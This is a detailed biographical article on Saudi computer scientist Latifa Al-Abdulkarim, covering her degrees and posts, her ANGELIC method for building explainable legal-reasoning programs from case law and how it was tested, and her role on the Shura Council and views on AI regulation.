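# Latifa Al-Abdulkarim: Saudi computer scientist, Shura Council member and UN adviser on AI

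## Education, career and public recognition

Latifa Mohammed Al-Abdulkarim (Arabic: لطيفة العبدالكريم) is a Saudi computer scientist who works on programs that decide legal cases and give reasons for their decisions. She received her doctorate from the University of Liverpool in 2017 and joined King Saud University in Riyadh as an assistant professor the same year. In October 2020 King Salman appointed her to the Shura Council, Saudi Arabia's consultative assembly, which English-language sources often call a parliament. In October 2023 she joined a United Nations advisory body on AI.

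She is known as a researcher mainly for ANGELIC, a method she developed with Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon for turning past court decisions into a program. Conference and magazine biographies tend to lead with her government and UN posts instead. Her papers may also be listed under the spellings AlAbdulkarim and Al-Abdulkareem.

### AI and law, explainability and AI ethics

AI and law is the research field that builds computer models of legal reasoning and applies AI to legal work. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Argumentation*, observe that outsiders' frequent picture of a machine deducing results from lists of facts and rules puts many lawyers off, because it leaves out most of what matters in legal reasoning. Much of the field deals with working out which parts of a client's story count in law. Al-Abdulkarim's doctoral thesis, *Representation Of Case Law For Argumentative Reasoning*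 (2017), presents the established view in three stages: evidence settles the facts, the facts justify labels that carry legal weight, and the labels determine who wins.

The World Economic Forum's short profile *Latifa AlAbdulkarim* describes ANGELIC as "explainable legal prediction". Explainability is the degree to which a system can give reasons for a particular output that a person can follow and check. Suppose a program predicts that a company will lose a lawsuit over a stolen trade secret. Even if the program is usually right, the prediction alone gives the company's lawyer no reasons to dispute. If the program also gives as a reason that the company had already shown the secret to outsiders, which favours the other side, the lawyer can check whether that happened and whether courts treat disclosure that way.

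AI ethics, a looser term, covers the harm that AI systems can do and what their makers and users owe to the people affected. In *About the Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics*, Lighthouse3, a technology research firm in Oakland, California, divides the subject into six areas: the safety of commercial systems, threats such as deepfakes and autonomous weapons, fairness and accountability, privacy and data rights, the effect of automation on people's lives and work, and the use of AI for social good. The firm puts explainability under fairness and accountability, as a guard against systems that repeat and amplify their makers' biases.

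That overlap helps explain how a specialist in legal reasoning came to sit on ethics committees. If a judge gives no reasons, the losing party has little to appeal against, and much the same is true when an agency relies on a computer's decision to refuse someone a benefit. Her talks have covered the same subjects. Saudipedia's *Latifa Mohammed al-Abdulkarim* (2023), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopedia, lists one in Munich on transparency in Supreme Court decisions, one on trust in AI at the International Telecommunication Union in Geneva in 2018, and one on the global governance of AI at a government forum in Dubai.

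### Degrees and posts

The same Saudipedia entry has the fullest dated account of her career, citing the Shura Council, King Saud University and the Saudi Press Agency. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at King Saud University in 2004. She then earned a qualification in software engineering in 2009, a master's in 2011 and her doctorate in 2017, all from Liverpool. The entry lists no post for her between 2004 and 2009.

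From 2016 to 2017, around the time she was finishing her doctorate, she worked as a researcher at Weightmans, a law firm in Liverpool. According to the World Economic Forum, she worked with Weightmans and the information company Thomson Reuters on applying ANGELIC to several areas of law in the United Kingdom. Her thesis had applied the method only to American cases.

King Saud University appointed her assistant professor in the Information Technology Department of its College of Computer and Information Sciences in 2017. She has stayed connected to the University of Liverpool as a visiting researcher. Saudipedia dates that role from 2016, but it more plausibly began when she left for Riyadh. Liverpool did not add her doctoral thesis to its repository until 27 April 2017, and universities do not normally treat their own doctoral students as visitors.

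Her main public appointments came quickly after that:

- 2018–2019: AI consultant to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology.
- 2020: member of the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- October 2020: member of the Shura Council, where she served on the committee for transport, communications and information technology.
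- October 2023: member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

She kept her university post when she took on these roles. *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, a profile in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that must date from after her UN appointment, still lists her as an assistant professor at King Saud University.

### Where the biographies disagree

The sources disagree mainly about Al-Abdulkarim's 2009 qualification in software engineering. Saudipedia lists it as a master's degree. *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, a speaker profile from the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's forum on internet policy, lists it as a postgraduate diploma, as do the World Economic Forum and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East profiles. A British postgraduate diploma usually covers the taught courses of a master's degree without the dissertation.

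The three sources that agree are not independent of one another, so their majority over the fourth does not settle the question. The Internet Governance Forum and World Economic Forum profiles share whole sentences almost word for word. The Internet Governance Forum and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East profiles both credit her with more than 17 years of applied research. Counted from her 2004 degree, that figure fits 2021, but the MIT Sloan profile dates from late 2023 at the earliest, so somebody probably copied the figure from an older text. All three profiles may well be based on a biography that she or her office supplied.

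Even so, the diploma is more likely. People rarely call their own master's degree a diploma, but an encyclopedia editor could easily have recorded a postgraduate diploma as a master's. Only a Liverpool award record could confirm which it was, since the repository entry for Al-Abdulkarim's thesis covers just the doctorate.

Sources describe Al-Abdulkarim's 2011 master's differently, but the descriptions can all be true. Saudipedia gives its subject as artificial intelligence, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives it as computer science. The Internet Governance Forum is more specific, listing a master's with distinction "in the domain of dialogues in multi-agent systems". A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act on their own and exchange messages, and research on their dialogues deals with who may ask, assert or withdraw a claim, and when. She could have taken a master's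 in computer science and written her dissertation on dialogues between programs, a subject that can fairly be called AI. The interest carried over into her doctorate, part of which breaks down the exchanges in US Supreme Court hearings into the moves of a dialogue.

Sources also differ on her department. International profiles call her an assistant professor "of Computer Science", which may describe her field rather than her department. Saudipedia places her in the Information Technology department and used the university as one of its sources, so Information Technology is more likely correct unless a staff record contradicts it.

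Some dates in the sources are inconsistent. Saudipedia dates her Shura appointment to 20 October 2020, while Arab News' *Mohammed bin Abdulkarim Al-Junaidal, Saudi Shoura Council member* (2020) gives 19 October for another of the 150 members appointed that month. The Saudipedia entry is itself dated early February or early July 2023, depending on how the date is read, but it mentions a UN body that did not exist until that October. An editor must have revised the text later without changing the date.

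### Memberships

Al-Abdulkarim has belonged to the International Association for AI and Law, the field's scholarly society, since 2013, according to Saudipedia. In 2018 she joined the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. The initiative, a project of the engineers' professional body, is best known for *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations for people who build such systems. In 2020 she joined the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on AI for Humanity and took part in its AI Tools for Executives project.

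The biographies record that she joined these groups but do not connect her with any particular chapter, report or proposal. Several hundred people contributed to the IEEE project, so membership alone is weak evidence that she influenced the result.

Saudipedia also lists her as a "member" of Athena SWAN in 2013–2014. Athena SWAN is a British charter for advancing women in science and engineering. Universities and their departments sign up to it, not individuals, so she probably sat on a team that handled Liverpool's participation.

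### The 2020 lists

In early 2020, Al-Abdulkarim was named on the list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics and mentioned in Forbes, and both honours recur in her biographies.

Mia Shah-Dand, the head of Lighthouse3, started the 100 Brilliant Women list in 2018. She explained in Northeastern University's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Was Named One of the 100 Most Brilliant Women* that she wanted to answer technology leaders who complained that they could not find accomplished, diverse women to hire. She closed an early edition by asking readers to send in the names she had missed.

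The 2020 edition appears to have come out in the week of 8 January, based on the University of Exeter's *IDSAI Theme Lead included on the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics"* (2020). In its announcement, Lighthouse3 reported that more than half the names were new and that it had given priority to under-represented groups. The firm acknowledged that the United States and Europe dominated the list, though it had added some new voices from other regions. In the passage on geography, it described Al-Abdulkarim as someone "originally from Saudi Arabia but now resides in the U.K." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her record, since by January 2020 she had held the Riyadh post for more than two years and had spent part of that time advising a Saudi ministry. She may have been dividing her time between Riyadh and the visiting position at Liverpool, or the firm may have used an old biography.

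Detailed selection rules are available for later editions. For the 2025 list, the Women in AI Ethics initiative required candidates to identify as women, work primarily on AI ethics, and actively promote both responsible AI and diversity. It gave priority to people from marginalised groups, including anyone from outside the United States. For the 2024 list, its committee encouraged self-nominations, asked for no references, and tried not to pick anyone twice. The 2020 procedure may have differed in detail, but that year's announcement shows the same preference for under-represented groups.

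Al-Abdulkarim's inclusion in the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list is decent evidence that people in the field outside Saudi Arabia had noticed her work before she entered the Shura Council, but it doesn't show how that work compares with anyone else's. Universities with someone on the list have tended to overstate what it means. Rutgers University's *2020 "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" List Includes Britt Paris* presents it as honouring "the most influential women" in their fields, whereas the organisers reject ranking and say they are looking for "hidden figures and unknown voices".

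The Forbes mention is weaker. On 19 March 2020 Mark Minevich included her in the second part of an article called "The Women Defining The 21st Century AI Movement". Minevich was a contributor, not a member of the magazine's staff, although the World Economic Forum profile calls the article a "Forbes list", which suggests a ranking by the staff. Champions Speakers, an agency that offers him as a speaker, lists him as an "AI Tech Columnist / Contributor" at Forbes for 2020, and WorkingNation's *Mark Minevich* includes Forbes among several outlets he contributes to. He works mainly as a venture capitalist and corporate adviser and runs his own firm, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Minevich*.

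Forbes contributors work somewhat independently of its newsroom. The Columbia Journalism Review writes that through this arrangement "just about anyone can publish under the Forbes banner", and another of its articles, on contributor networks in general, quotes a content consultant who found "very little oversight" in them. This doesn't make Minevich's choices bad, but the honour most likely reflects his own judgement as a consultant, with Forbes supplying the platform.

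Champions Speakers lists Minevich as a 2020 member of the World Economic Forum's council on AI for humanity, which Al-Abdulkarim joined that year. Neither his entry nor hers gives a month, so they may have become colleagues before or after the article came out.

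## Research on programs that decide legal cases

In the United States and England, much of the law lies in past court decisions, or precedents, and courts have to decide new disputes in line with them. Precedents are harder to program than statutes because a statute is a list of rules, while a precedent is a long text about one dispute, whose facts never quite match those of the next. Al-Abdulkarim developed ANGELIC to deal with this problem in her Liverpool thesis, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon supervised.

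Researchers had been writing law directly into code since the 1980s. In *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) recount that this worked for the British Nationality Act, which was short and simply drafted. A team of two then spent several months coding the much larger and much-amended Supplementary Benefits Act, with disappointing results. Al-Abdulkarim and her colleagues attribute this to the lack of a design, above the level of code, that several people could share and check. Their method provides such a design for case law. It serves roughly the same purpose as an entity-relationship diagram, which database designers use to show what a database will hold.

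### Factors and abstract dialectical frameworks

The method's basic material comes from CATO, a program described by Vincent Aleven in 1997 that taught American law students to argue from precedent. CATO treats each trade-secrets case as a set of factors, drawn from a list of 26. Each factor is a recurring pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, bribery of an employee by the defendant favours the plaintiff, the company that is suing, while a lack of security measures by the plaintiff favours the defendant. Aleven arranged the factors in a hierarchy, so that a promise not to disclose the secret, for instance, supports the broader conclusion that the two sides had a confidential relationship.

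To make such a hierarchy run as a program, Al-Abdulkarim and her supervisors used an abstract dialectical framework, or ADF. The computer scientists Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran had introduced ADFs in 2010 as a generalisation of an older model. In that model, arguments can only attack one another, and an argument is accepted only if every argument attacking it is rejected. Legal reasons also support conclusions, so the older model suited them poorly. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already argued in a 2014 conference paper for using ADFs with legal cases.

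An ADF has three parts, written (S, L, C):

- S is a set of statements, such as "the information was a trade secret".
- L is a set of links between pairs of statements, recording which statements each one depends on.
- C contains one acceptance condition for each statement. For a statement s, the condition is a function C_s: 2^par(s) → {true, false}, where par(s) is the set of statements that s depends on.

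The expression 2^par(s) covers every combination of those statements that could be accepted. Suppose that being a trade secret depends on whether the information was valuable and whether its owner made efforts to keep it secret. The condition must assign true or false to each of the four possible combinations, and here it assigns true only when both statements hold.

The networks in this research contain no loops, so a program can start with the factors and work upwards, accepting or rejecting every statement. The method therefore needs little of the mathematics of ADFs. In *ANGELIC II*, a later revision of the method, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) stopped calling the structure an ADF because it used none of an ADF's special properties.

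### From precedents to a program

ANGELIC stands for "ADF for kNowledGe Encapsulation of Legal Information from Cases". An analyst first reads decisions and lists the factors that mattered in them, or uses an existing list. The analyst then groups the factors under broader statements, and those under legal issues, until a single question is at the top. In the trade-secrets model, that question is whether the defendant misappropriated a trade secret. The answer depends on whether the information was a trade secret, whether the defendant misappropriated it, and whether the defendant had ownership rights in it.

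Next, the analyst writes an acceptance condition for every statement above the level of the factors. Each condition is an ordered list of tests, and the program stops at the first one that applies. For the statement that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, the tests run as follows:

1. Reject if the plaintiff waived confidentiality.
2. Accept if the defendant knew the information was confidential.
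3. Accept if the defendant used restricted materials.
4. Reject if the agreement was not specific.
5. Accept if the defendant agreed not to disclose.
6. Accept if there was a noncompetition agreement.
7. Otherwise reject.

The order of the tests expresses much of the law. A vague agreement defeats a promise of secrecy because test 4 comes before test 5. But it does not help a defendant who knew the information was confidential, because test 2 has already decided the issue.

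The defaults also involve legal judgement. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues noticed that many decisions never discussed whether the information was valuable or whether the defendant had used it, although a plaintiff needs both to win. They assumed that nobody had contested these points and made "accept" the default.

The last steps are more mechanical. The programmer rewrites each test as a clause in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and adds a line of text for the program to print when the clause applies. The team then runs the program on decided cases. Where its result differs from the court's, they reread the decision to find out why. Because each statement has its own short list of tests, they can usually fix one without rethinking the rest.

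### A worked example

This invented dispute is an illustration and was not one of the test cases. A bakery guards a recipe with security measures. An employee who has promised not to disclose it leaves and starts selling an identical cake, and the bakery sues. Three factors apply, all for the plaintiff: security measures, a promise not to disclose, and identical products. Now add one factor for the defendant, that competitors already knew the recipe. Under the conditions in the 2016 paper, the results are these:

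| Statement | Original dispute | Competitors knew the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The information was known or available elsewhere | Rejected by default | Accepted: competitors knew it |
| It was valuable | Accepted by default | Rejected: it was known or available |
| The bakery tried to keep it secret | Accepted: security measures | Accepted: security measures |
| It was a trade secret | Accepted | Rejected |
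| There was a confidential relationship | Accepted: promise not to disclose | Accepted: promise not to disclose |
| The former employee used the information | Accepted: identical products | Accepted: identical products |
| Decision | For the bakery | For the former employee |

The extra factor reverses the decision, and the explanation changes only along the path from that factor to the top. The former employee still broke a promise, but there was no longer a trade secret to misappropriate. The bakery's lawyer can see the need to dispute what competitors knew, since more evidence about the promise would not help.

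The actual program prints a similar list in plain English, with the words "accepted that" marking a default. The program stops at the first test that applies, so it reports the winning line of argument but leaves out most of what the losing side could have argued, which makes it less useful to anyone preparing an appeal. It also cites no precedents, whereas real judgments cite them constantly.

### Tests on decided cases

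Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues tested the method on 47 cases from three areas of American law. The largest group was 32 trade-secrets cases, for which they reused CATO's factors. The first version of the program produced the same outcome as the court in 25 of them, or 78%. Plaintiffs had won 22 of the 32, so predicting a win for the plaintiff every time would have been correct in 69% of cases.

The authors compare this result with those of earlier systems, most of which come from a separate study by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley. HYPO and CATO compare a new case with precedents. Issue-Based Prediction adds a logical model of the legal issues, naive Bayes is a standard statistical method, and AGATHA searches for a theory that fits the precedents.

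| System | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ANGELIC, first version | 32 | 78% |
| ANGELIC, after changes | 32 | 97% |
| AGATHA | 32 | 84–93% |
| Issue-Based Prediction | 186 | 91% |
| Naive Bayes | 186 | 87% |
| CATO | about 190 | 78% |
| HYPO | 186 | 68% |

Only AGATHA was tested on the same 32 cases. Some analyses of the larger set were not public, so the researchers could not use that set. HYPO scored low mainly because it gave no answer in 50 cases, while ANGELIC always gives one.

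The fairest comparison is between ANGELIC's 78% and CATO's 78%, since both rest on the same analysis of the law. The equal scores suggest that the new structure reproduced the knowledge in CATO more simply but added little accuracy. The 97% is not directly comparable, because the researchers reached it by studying the errors and correcting them on the same cases.

All seven errors were cases that the plaintiff had won. In five of them, the product could be reverse engineered, meaning that a competitor could work out the secret by examining it. The program rejected the claims for that reason, although the courts had not. The researchers found two exceptions in the decisions, for unique products and for defendants who had used restricted materials. Adding these exceptions to the program raised its score to 29. The researchers then raised it to 31 by removing a factor from their description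 of one further case and adding a factor to their description of another.

The change to the rules is more convincing than the changes to the cases. The exceptions have support in several judgments and would apply to future disputes. Relabelling a case once the outcome is known is riskier, even when the judgment supports the new label, as it did here. For *Goldberg v. Medtronic*, one of the two relabelled cases, the paper reports that the program finds for the plaintiff once the factor for public disclosure is removed. But when the printed rules are applied by hand, the claim still fails for lack of any effort to keep the secret, so the program seems to have differed slightly from the published design.

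The last error, in *Space Aero*, came from the inherited description of the case, which listed no security measures by the plaintiff, although the court had found the plaintiff's precautions reasonably sufficient. Correcting that, and adding that the defendants knew the information was confidential, would give the right answer here too. The authors warn that a practical system would need a larger set of test cases to guard against over-fitting, or tailoring the rules to the examples at hand.

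The second area was much smaller, with only five cases. Four were old cases about who owns a hunted animal (a fox, some ducks, some fish and a whale), and the fifth was a modern one about a valuable baseball that a fan almost caught before a crowd knocked him down. The program decided all five correctly. Because the cases were few and well studied, and the list of factors already existed, this result mainly shows that the method can be applied to another subject.

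### The claim about Supreme Court opinions

The third group of cases that Al-Abdulkarim and her colleagues tested consisted of ten US Supreme Court cases on the "automobile exception", which lets police search a vehicle without a warrant in some circumstances because it could be driven away. The program matched the Court's decision in nine. Some biographical accounts overstate this test by crediting ANGELIC with predicting the Court's opinions.

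This was the hardest of the three exercises because nobody had published a full analysis of these cases, so the team had to identify the factors from the judgments. But they wrote the acceptance conditions from the same ten cases they used to test the program. All ten were decades old, and the side defending the search had won seven. The score of nine out of ten shows that the program reproduced a body of law its builders had just read, but not how it would do on a case the Court had yet to decide. The program prints findings and an outcome but does not write opinions.

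The tenth case, *California v. Acevedo* (1991), shows why real prediction would be difficult. Police had grounds to search only a container in a car's boot, not the whole car. The program followed earlier decisions that required a warrant in that situation, but the Court used the case to abandon that rule. The authors accept that their program cannot detect when judges are about to change the law, and they recommend the method only for areas where the law is settled.

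The claim may come partly from the section of her thesis on the Court's oral hearings, in which the justices question lawyers before deciding a case. Al-Abdulkarim used the speakers' moves to build a tree of issues, factors and facts for each participant. The merged trees could then be used to build an ADF. She illustrated the model with two cases about vehicle searches, but this did not test its ability to predict decisions.

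Al-Abdulkarim began this research early in her doctorate. In December 2013 she presented "Dialogue Interactions in Oral Hearings" in Bologna at the doctoral consortium of JURIX, an international conference on legal knowledge systems. The paper appears in Palmirani and Sartor (2013), *Proceedings of the First JURIX Doctoral Consortium and Poster Sessions*. According to biographical accounts, she won the consortium's award for best contribution.

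### Hearing-loss claims at Weightmans

The best-documented practical use of ANGELIC is a prototype for the law firm Weightmans, which defends employers and their insurers against claims that noise at work damaged people's hearing. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues (2019) report in *Noise induced hearing loss* that the firm was instructed on about 5,000 such claims a year. When a claim was paid, the average payment was around £3,700. Because the claims were so small and numerous, the firm wanted staff with less expertise to apply the known arguments quickly and consistently.

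The team worked from a 35-page guide to the subject, a checklist of 18 questions that staff already used, some anonymised cases and conversations with Weightmans' specialists. They based the first hierarchy on the guide and held back the checklist and cases for testing. They used the checklist to see whether the lowest level matched questions that staff could answer, and the cases to see whether the model could reproduce the arguments used in them. The specialists then asked for corrections, none of which affected the main issues. The final model had 3 issues, 20 intermediate statements and 14 factors.

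One of its statements is that the employer breached its duty. Any one of several failures is enough to establish this, such as taking no measures to reduce noise or not telling the employee about the risks. If none applies, the default is no breach. Case handlers enter the facts through a form with three or four questions on each screen. The program was built to find plausible ways to challenge or reduce the claim, not to give a neutral ruling on who deserves to win.

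The paper describes the work as a feasibility study and states that the system "has not been fielded". It gives no figures for the prototype's accuracy or the time it saved. Three of the six authors worked for Weightmans, so the account of the firm's enthusiasm comes partly from the firm itself. Still, Weightmans continued with the method. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list later models for manual handling injuries and occupiers' liability, and mention that the hearing-loss model's section on time limits could be reused in other insurance work.

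The work with Thomson Reuters is much less well documented. The World Economic Forum's profile mentions it, but the hearing-loss paper names only other software companies, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2023 list of ANGELIC applications omits it. There may have been a confidential or unpublished project, but no paper or company record has been found that shows what the collaboration produced.

### Human analysis and language models

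ANGELIC's main limitation is the amount of human work it needs. People have to build the model and then decide which factors are present in each new case. The second task may be harder to eliminate, because it recurs with every case and can require legal judgement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Boeing, which sued a supplier that had gone on making aircraft windows to Boeing's design. Boeing had disclosed its secret to an outsider if a supplier is like a customer, but not if a supplier is like a subcontractor. The original method took the answer as given. Their revision adds questions to guide the user and records the legal source of each rule, but difficult analogies still depend on a person's opinion.

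Al-Abdulkarim and her colleagues reply that the same labour makes the reasoning open to inspection. In an earlier conference paper on the hearing-loss project, published in 2017, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues stress that a human analyst produces the knowledge and that the program does not learn it from cases. A lawyer can therefore read a rule and object to it. In the 2017 version, one test for breach of duty requires that the employer provided no health surveillance *and* no risk assessment. In the 2019 version these are separate tests, and either failure is enough. Anyone who reads the two lists can find this change, which is substantial for an employer.

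In 2019 the usual alternative was a statistical model that predicted outcomes from text. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues discussed one that classified judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. They doubted that a law firm could accept so many errors, but they mainly objected that the model output only "violation" or "no violation". The words with the most weight in one of its topics included "court", "January" and "September", which no lawyer could use as an argument. They also described an older experiment in which a neural network classified over 98% of cases correctly without having learned the law, since it ignored 4 of the 12 relevant factors.

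The complaint about yes-or-no answers no longer applies, because a lawyer can now give a language model a file and get back several pages of arguments. But the concern about reasons remains in a different form. Each reason ANGELIC prints comes from the rule it has just applied, whereas a language model's explanation, even an excellent one, may not describe how the model reached its answer. This may hardly matter to a firm that only wants good arguments, since a lawyer can check them on their merits. It matters more to an agency that decides claims itself and has to show that it treated similar people alike.

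The two approaches could also be combined, with a language model picking out the factors from the file and an explicit set of rules then deciding the case. In the 2019 paper, Al-Abdulkarim and her co-authors hoped that machine learning would help with the first step, but warned that 80% accuracy would probably be too low. If a system identified each of the 14 hearing-loss factors correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 14 right in only about 4% of cases. At 99% per factor, it would do so in about 87%. Not every mistake would change the outcome, but the language model would have to identify factors very reliably for the rules to be much use. Language models could probably also draft the hierarchy and its rules for experts to correct, which would save much of the original work.

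Researchers at Liverpool have since moved in this direction. In 2023 Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed using machine learning to identify factors. Atkinson's *AI and law*, an article in the magazine *Science in Parliament* in spring 2025, described an AI revolution "in full swing" across the professions. The University of Liverpool says its research in the field now includes hybrid systems that combine AI techniques to help process and sort cases, including some from the European Court of Human Rights. In *From a KTP project to transforming how the legal sector uses AI*, the university also reports a partnership with Fletchers Solicitors, a medical negligence firm, as part of its work on explainable models that help predict outcomes.

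Al-Abdulkarim's part in ANGELIC is well documented up to the hearing-loss paper of 2019. She did not co-write the later *ANGELIC II*, and the university does not list her among the researchers in its current group.

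## Saudi AI policy and the Shura Council

Al-Abdulkarim's first known government work was as an AI consultant to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology in 2018 and 2019. Saudipedia gives these dates but doesn't describe her duties. Her profiles on the Internet Governance Forum and World Economic Forum sites claim a much larger role for her, as an adviser "leading the national strategic direction of AI and AI governance" and a contributor to G20 AI policy.

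Neither profile names a strategy, report or G20 paper that she worked on. As with her degrees, the profiles share wording, so they probably count as one source. The timing also makes "leading" hard to accept as it stands. Saudi Arabia created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) to run national AI policy in 2019, the year her consultancy ended, and SDAIA launched the national strategy in October 2020. She may well have worked on earlier plans inside the ministry, and she could have contributed to the AI principles that the G20 adopted in June 2019. But governments rarely name consultants in their policies, so only ministry or G20 papers would show what she did. Without them, the safe description is that she advised the ministry on AI.

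### What the council can do

The Shura Council has existed under its present name since 1927, according to Saudipedia's *Shura Council* (2020). The king appoints the speaker and all 150 other members. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of parliaments, reports that a royal order of December 2016 reserves at least a fifth of the seats for women. Members serve four Islamic lunar years, about six weeks less than four Gregorian years, and the king can reappoint them.

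Under the Shura Council Law of 1992 and its later amendments, the council studies draft laws, treaties and the annual reports of government bodies, then sends its resolutions to the king. It cannot make law itself. If the council and the cabinet agree, the king can approve the result. If they disagree, the council reconsiders the matter and the king decides. New laws take effect by royal decree. Members' duties also include suggesting new laws and amendments, according to a government job description published by the Saudi Human Resources Development Fund (HRDF).

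Much of the council's work is routine. The newspaper Okaz reports that at one recent planning meeting, the council's leadership sent 29 items forward for debate, including the annual reports of three universities, some draft laws, and agreements on investment, energy and civil aviation. According to Okaz, the council used another session to tell the health ministry to fill staffing gaps and to call for closer policing of misleading health content online. A member with a technical background could be useful here, mostly by improving drafts and asking agencies awkward questions about their reports.

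The MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East profile goes further, stating that Al-Abdulkarim "leads the drafting and review of regulations on data and emerging technologies", but it gives no example. All members review drafts as part of their job. Leading the work would normally mean chairing a committee or sponsoring a bill, and the profile mentions neither.

### Her two terms

Saudipedia dates her appointment to 20 October 2020, which is probably the day her term began. The royal order is dated 1 Rabi al-Awwal 1442, or 18 October, according to *السير الذاتية لأعضاء مجلس الشورى الذي صدر أمر ملكي بتكوين أعضائه* (2020), a collection of the new members' CVs on the financial news site Argaam. The following term started on 3 Rabi al-Awwal 1446, and four lunar years before that is 20 October 2020.

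She sat on the committee for transport, communications and information technology. Saudipedia gives no dates for her time on the committee, and the council re-forms its committees every year, so she may have moved since. Okaz listed four women as committee chairs after the 2026 re-formation, and she was not one of them.

King Salman reappointed her in 2024. *Shoura Council welcomes 19 new female members* (Dalia Bnjabi, 2024) lists her among the women serving a second or third term, which must be her second. The list is the newspaper's, not the council's, but the Internet Governance Forum (2024) also described her as a member that December. The new term began on 6 September 2024 (*King Salman reconstitutes Shoura Council and Council of Senior Scholars*, Saudi Gazette, 2024) and should run until late July 2028, so she is very likely still a member. A May 2026 copy of her Saudipedia entry gives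 the council as her current position, but this adds little because the text dates from 2023.

Her part in the council's own debates is much harder to trace. Okaz tends to attribute demands made in sessions to the whole council, and an Arabic search for her remarks on data or AI found none. The search was far from exhaustive, so she may have spoken often. For now, the best evidence of her views comes from her remarks to foreign legislators and officials at international conferences.

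### Where Saudi AI rules come from

Most of the Saudi AI rules on record came from SDAIA and did not need to pass through the Shura Council as laws. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, listed them at a forum in Riyadh in December 2024 (transcript in Digital Watch, *Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI*, 2024). SDAIA announced a national AI ethics framework in 2022. It later added guidelines on deepfakes and generative AI, a framework for adopting AI in public bodies and companies, and others for job titles and university courses. To encourage organisations to follow the ethics framework, SDAIA awards badges to those that register on a platform and complete surveys, based on how well they do. Twenty public and private bodies had received badges by then.

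A badge rewards those who comply voluntarily, but it gives citizens no way to challenge a decision. Binding duties, such as having a person review an automated refusal on request, would normally require a law, on which the council would have a say. In October 2026, *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* (Hussain, 2026) described transport and logistics companies weighing faster automated responses against human judgement and accountability. This issue falls within the remit of the committee on which Al-Abdulkarim sat. The council can also question government bodies about their annual reports, which gives members some influence over guidelines they never voted on.

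### Her case for flexible regulation

She made her fullest public statement on regulation at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023. She shared a panel with the Nepali MP Sumana Shrestha and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was working on the EU's AI Act. The record is the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *The Role of Parliamentarians in Shaping a Trusted Internet Empowering All People* (2023), which the organisers warn may contain errors.

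Al-Abdulkarim argued that traditional, rigid rules don't suit technology. She said regulators should be "in the loop" while companies develop systems, because people who stay in the office writing ideas don't know what is happening in practice. She wanted parliaments to form cross-committee groups to decide what technology to regulate, how and why, and to check that new rules fit with existing ones. She also wanted parliaments to oversee the bodies that apply the rules.

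The moderator, a Swiss official, objected that a law takes about five years in his country, by which time the technology has changed. She replied that Saudi Arabia had spent almost ten years on the "PTPL", as it appears in the captions. This is almost certainly the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which the king issued in 2021 and which took effect a few weeks before she spoke. She said parliaments should start drafting long-term laws immediately, since they cannot know when they will need them. Meanwhile, governments should run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and use the results to improve the draft. She also suggested "policy labs" inside innovation centres to follow what entrepreneurs are building.

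This is a sensible answer to the problem of slow laws, but a sandbox covers only the companies that join it. Someone harmed by a product outside it could wait ten years for the law. Al-Abdulkarim partly addressed this by asking governments to monitor compliance with existing data and cybersecurity policies while the law was being prepared. Benifei raised another problem, warning the panel about vested interests and saying that legislators needed enough autonomy from them. Regulators who work closely with developers learn more about the technology, but they may also come to see it as the developers do.

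Benifei and Al-Abdulkarim also differed on what laws should address, though neither pursued the point. Benifei wanted laws to deal mainly with the uses of AI, so that they would outlast any one technology. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf had urged the same in his opening remarks. Al-Abdulkarim's first question was "what exact technology" needed regulating, but she may have been speaking loosely, since she also wanted legislators to follow new use cases.

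Her most practical proposal, which came from her own research field, was that parliaments use AI tools to summarise and compare laws, because members often have little time to understand a great deal of material. Language models have since made this much easier, though a member relying on a summary still needs a way to check that it hasn't left out an exception.

She said that countries should start from shared international principles, such as UNESCO's, and then select those that matter most to them, given their values, cultural norms and existing laws. She gave Saudi Arabia as an example, saying it had chosen its principles, picked a body to look after them and given government agencies incentives to comply. This selective approach makes a global text easier to adopt, but a government may be tempted to leave out the principles that would restrain it most. She did not say which principles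 Saudi Arabia had selected or whether it had left any out.

An audience member from Pakistan then asked what rules could stop a state from shutting down the internet for political gain. Al-Abdulkarim had trouble following the question and asked to hear it again. She replied that Saudi Arabia did not have this problem and that the Inter-Parliamentary Union should take it up with countries that did. She added that those countries could learn from best practice so as not to control internet access "no matter what". Shrestha and Benifei answered more directly that members of parliament should make the government show that a shutdown was necessary and proportionate. That advice is harder for an appointed council to follow than for an elected parliament, although Al-Abdulkarim had named oversight as one of a member's main roles.

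### The Riyadh sessions

The Shura Council helped to convene the programme for legislators at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024. A Pakistani senator thanked the council for this in an opening-day speech, captioned in the forum's *Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI* (2024). Al-Abdulkarim therefore moderated her two sessions partly as a host. Many of her remarks were questions or summaries of what a speaker had just said, so they are poor evidence of her own opinions.

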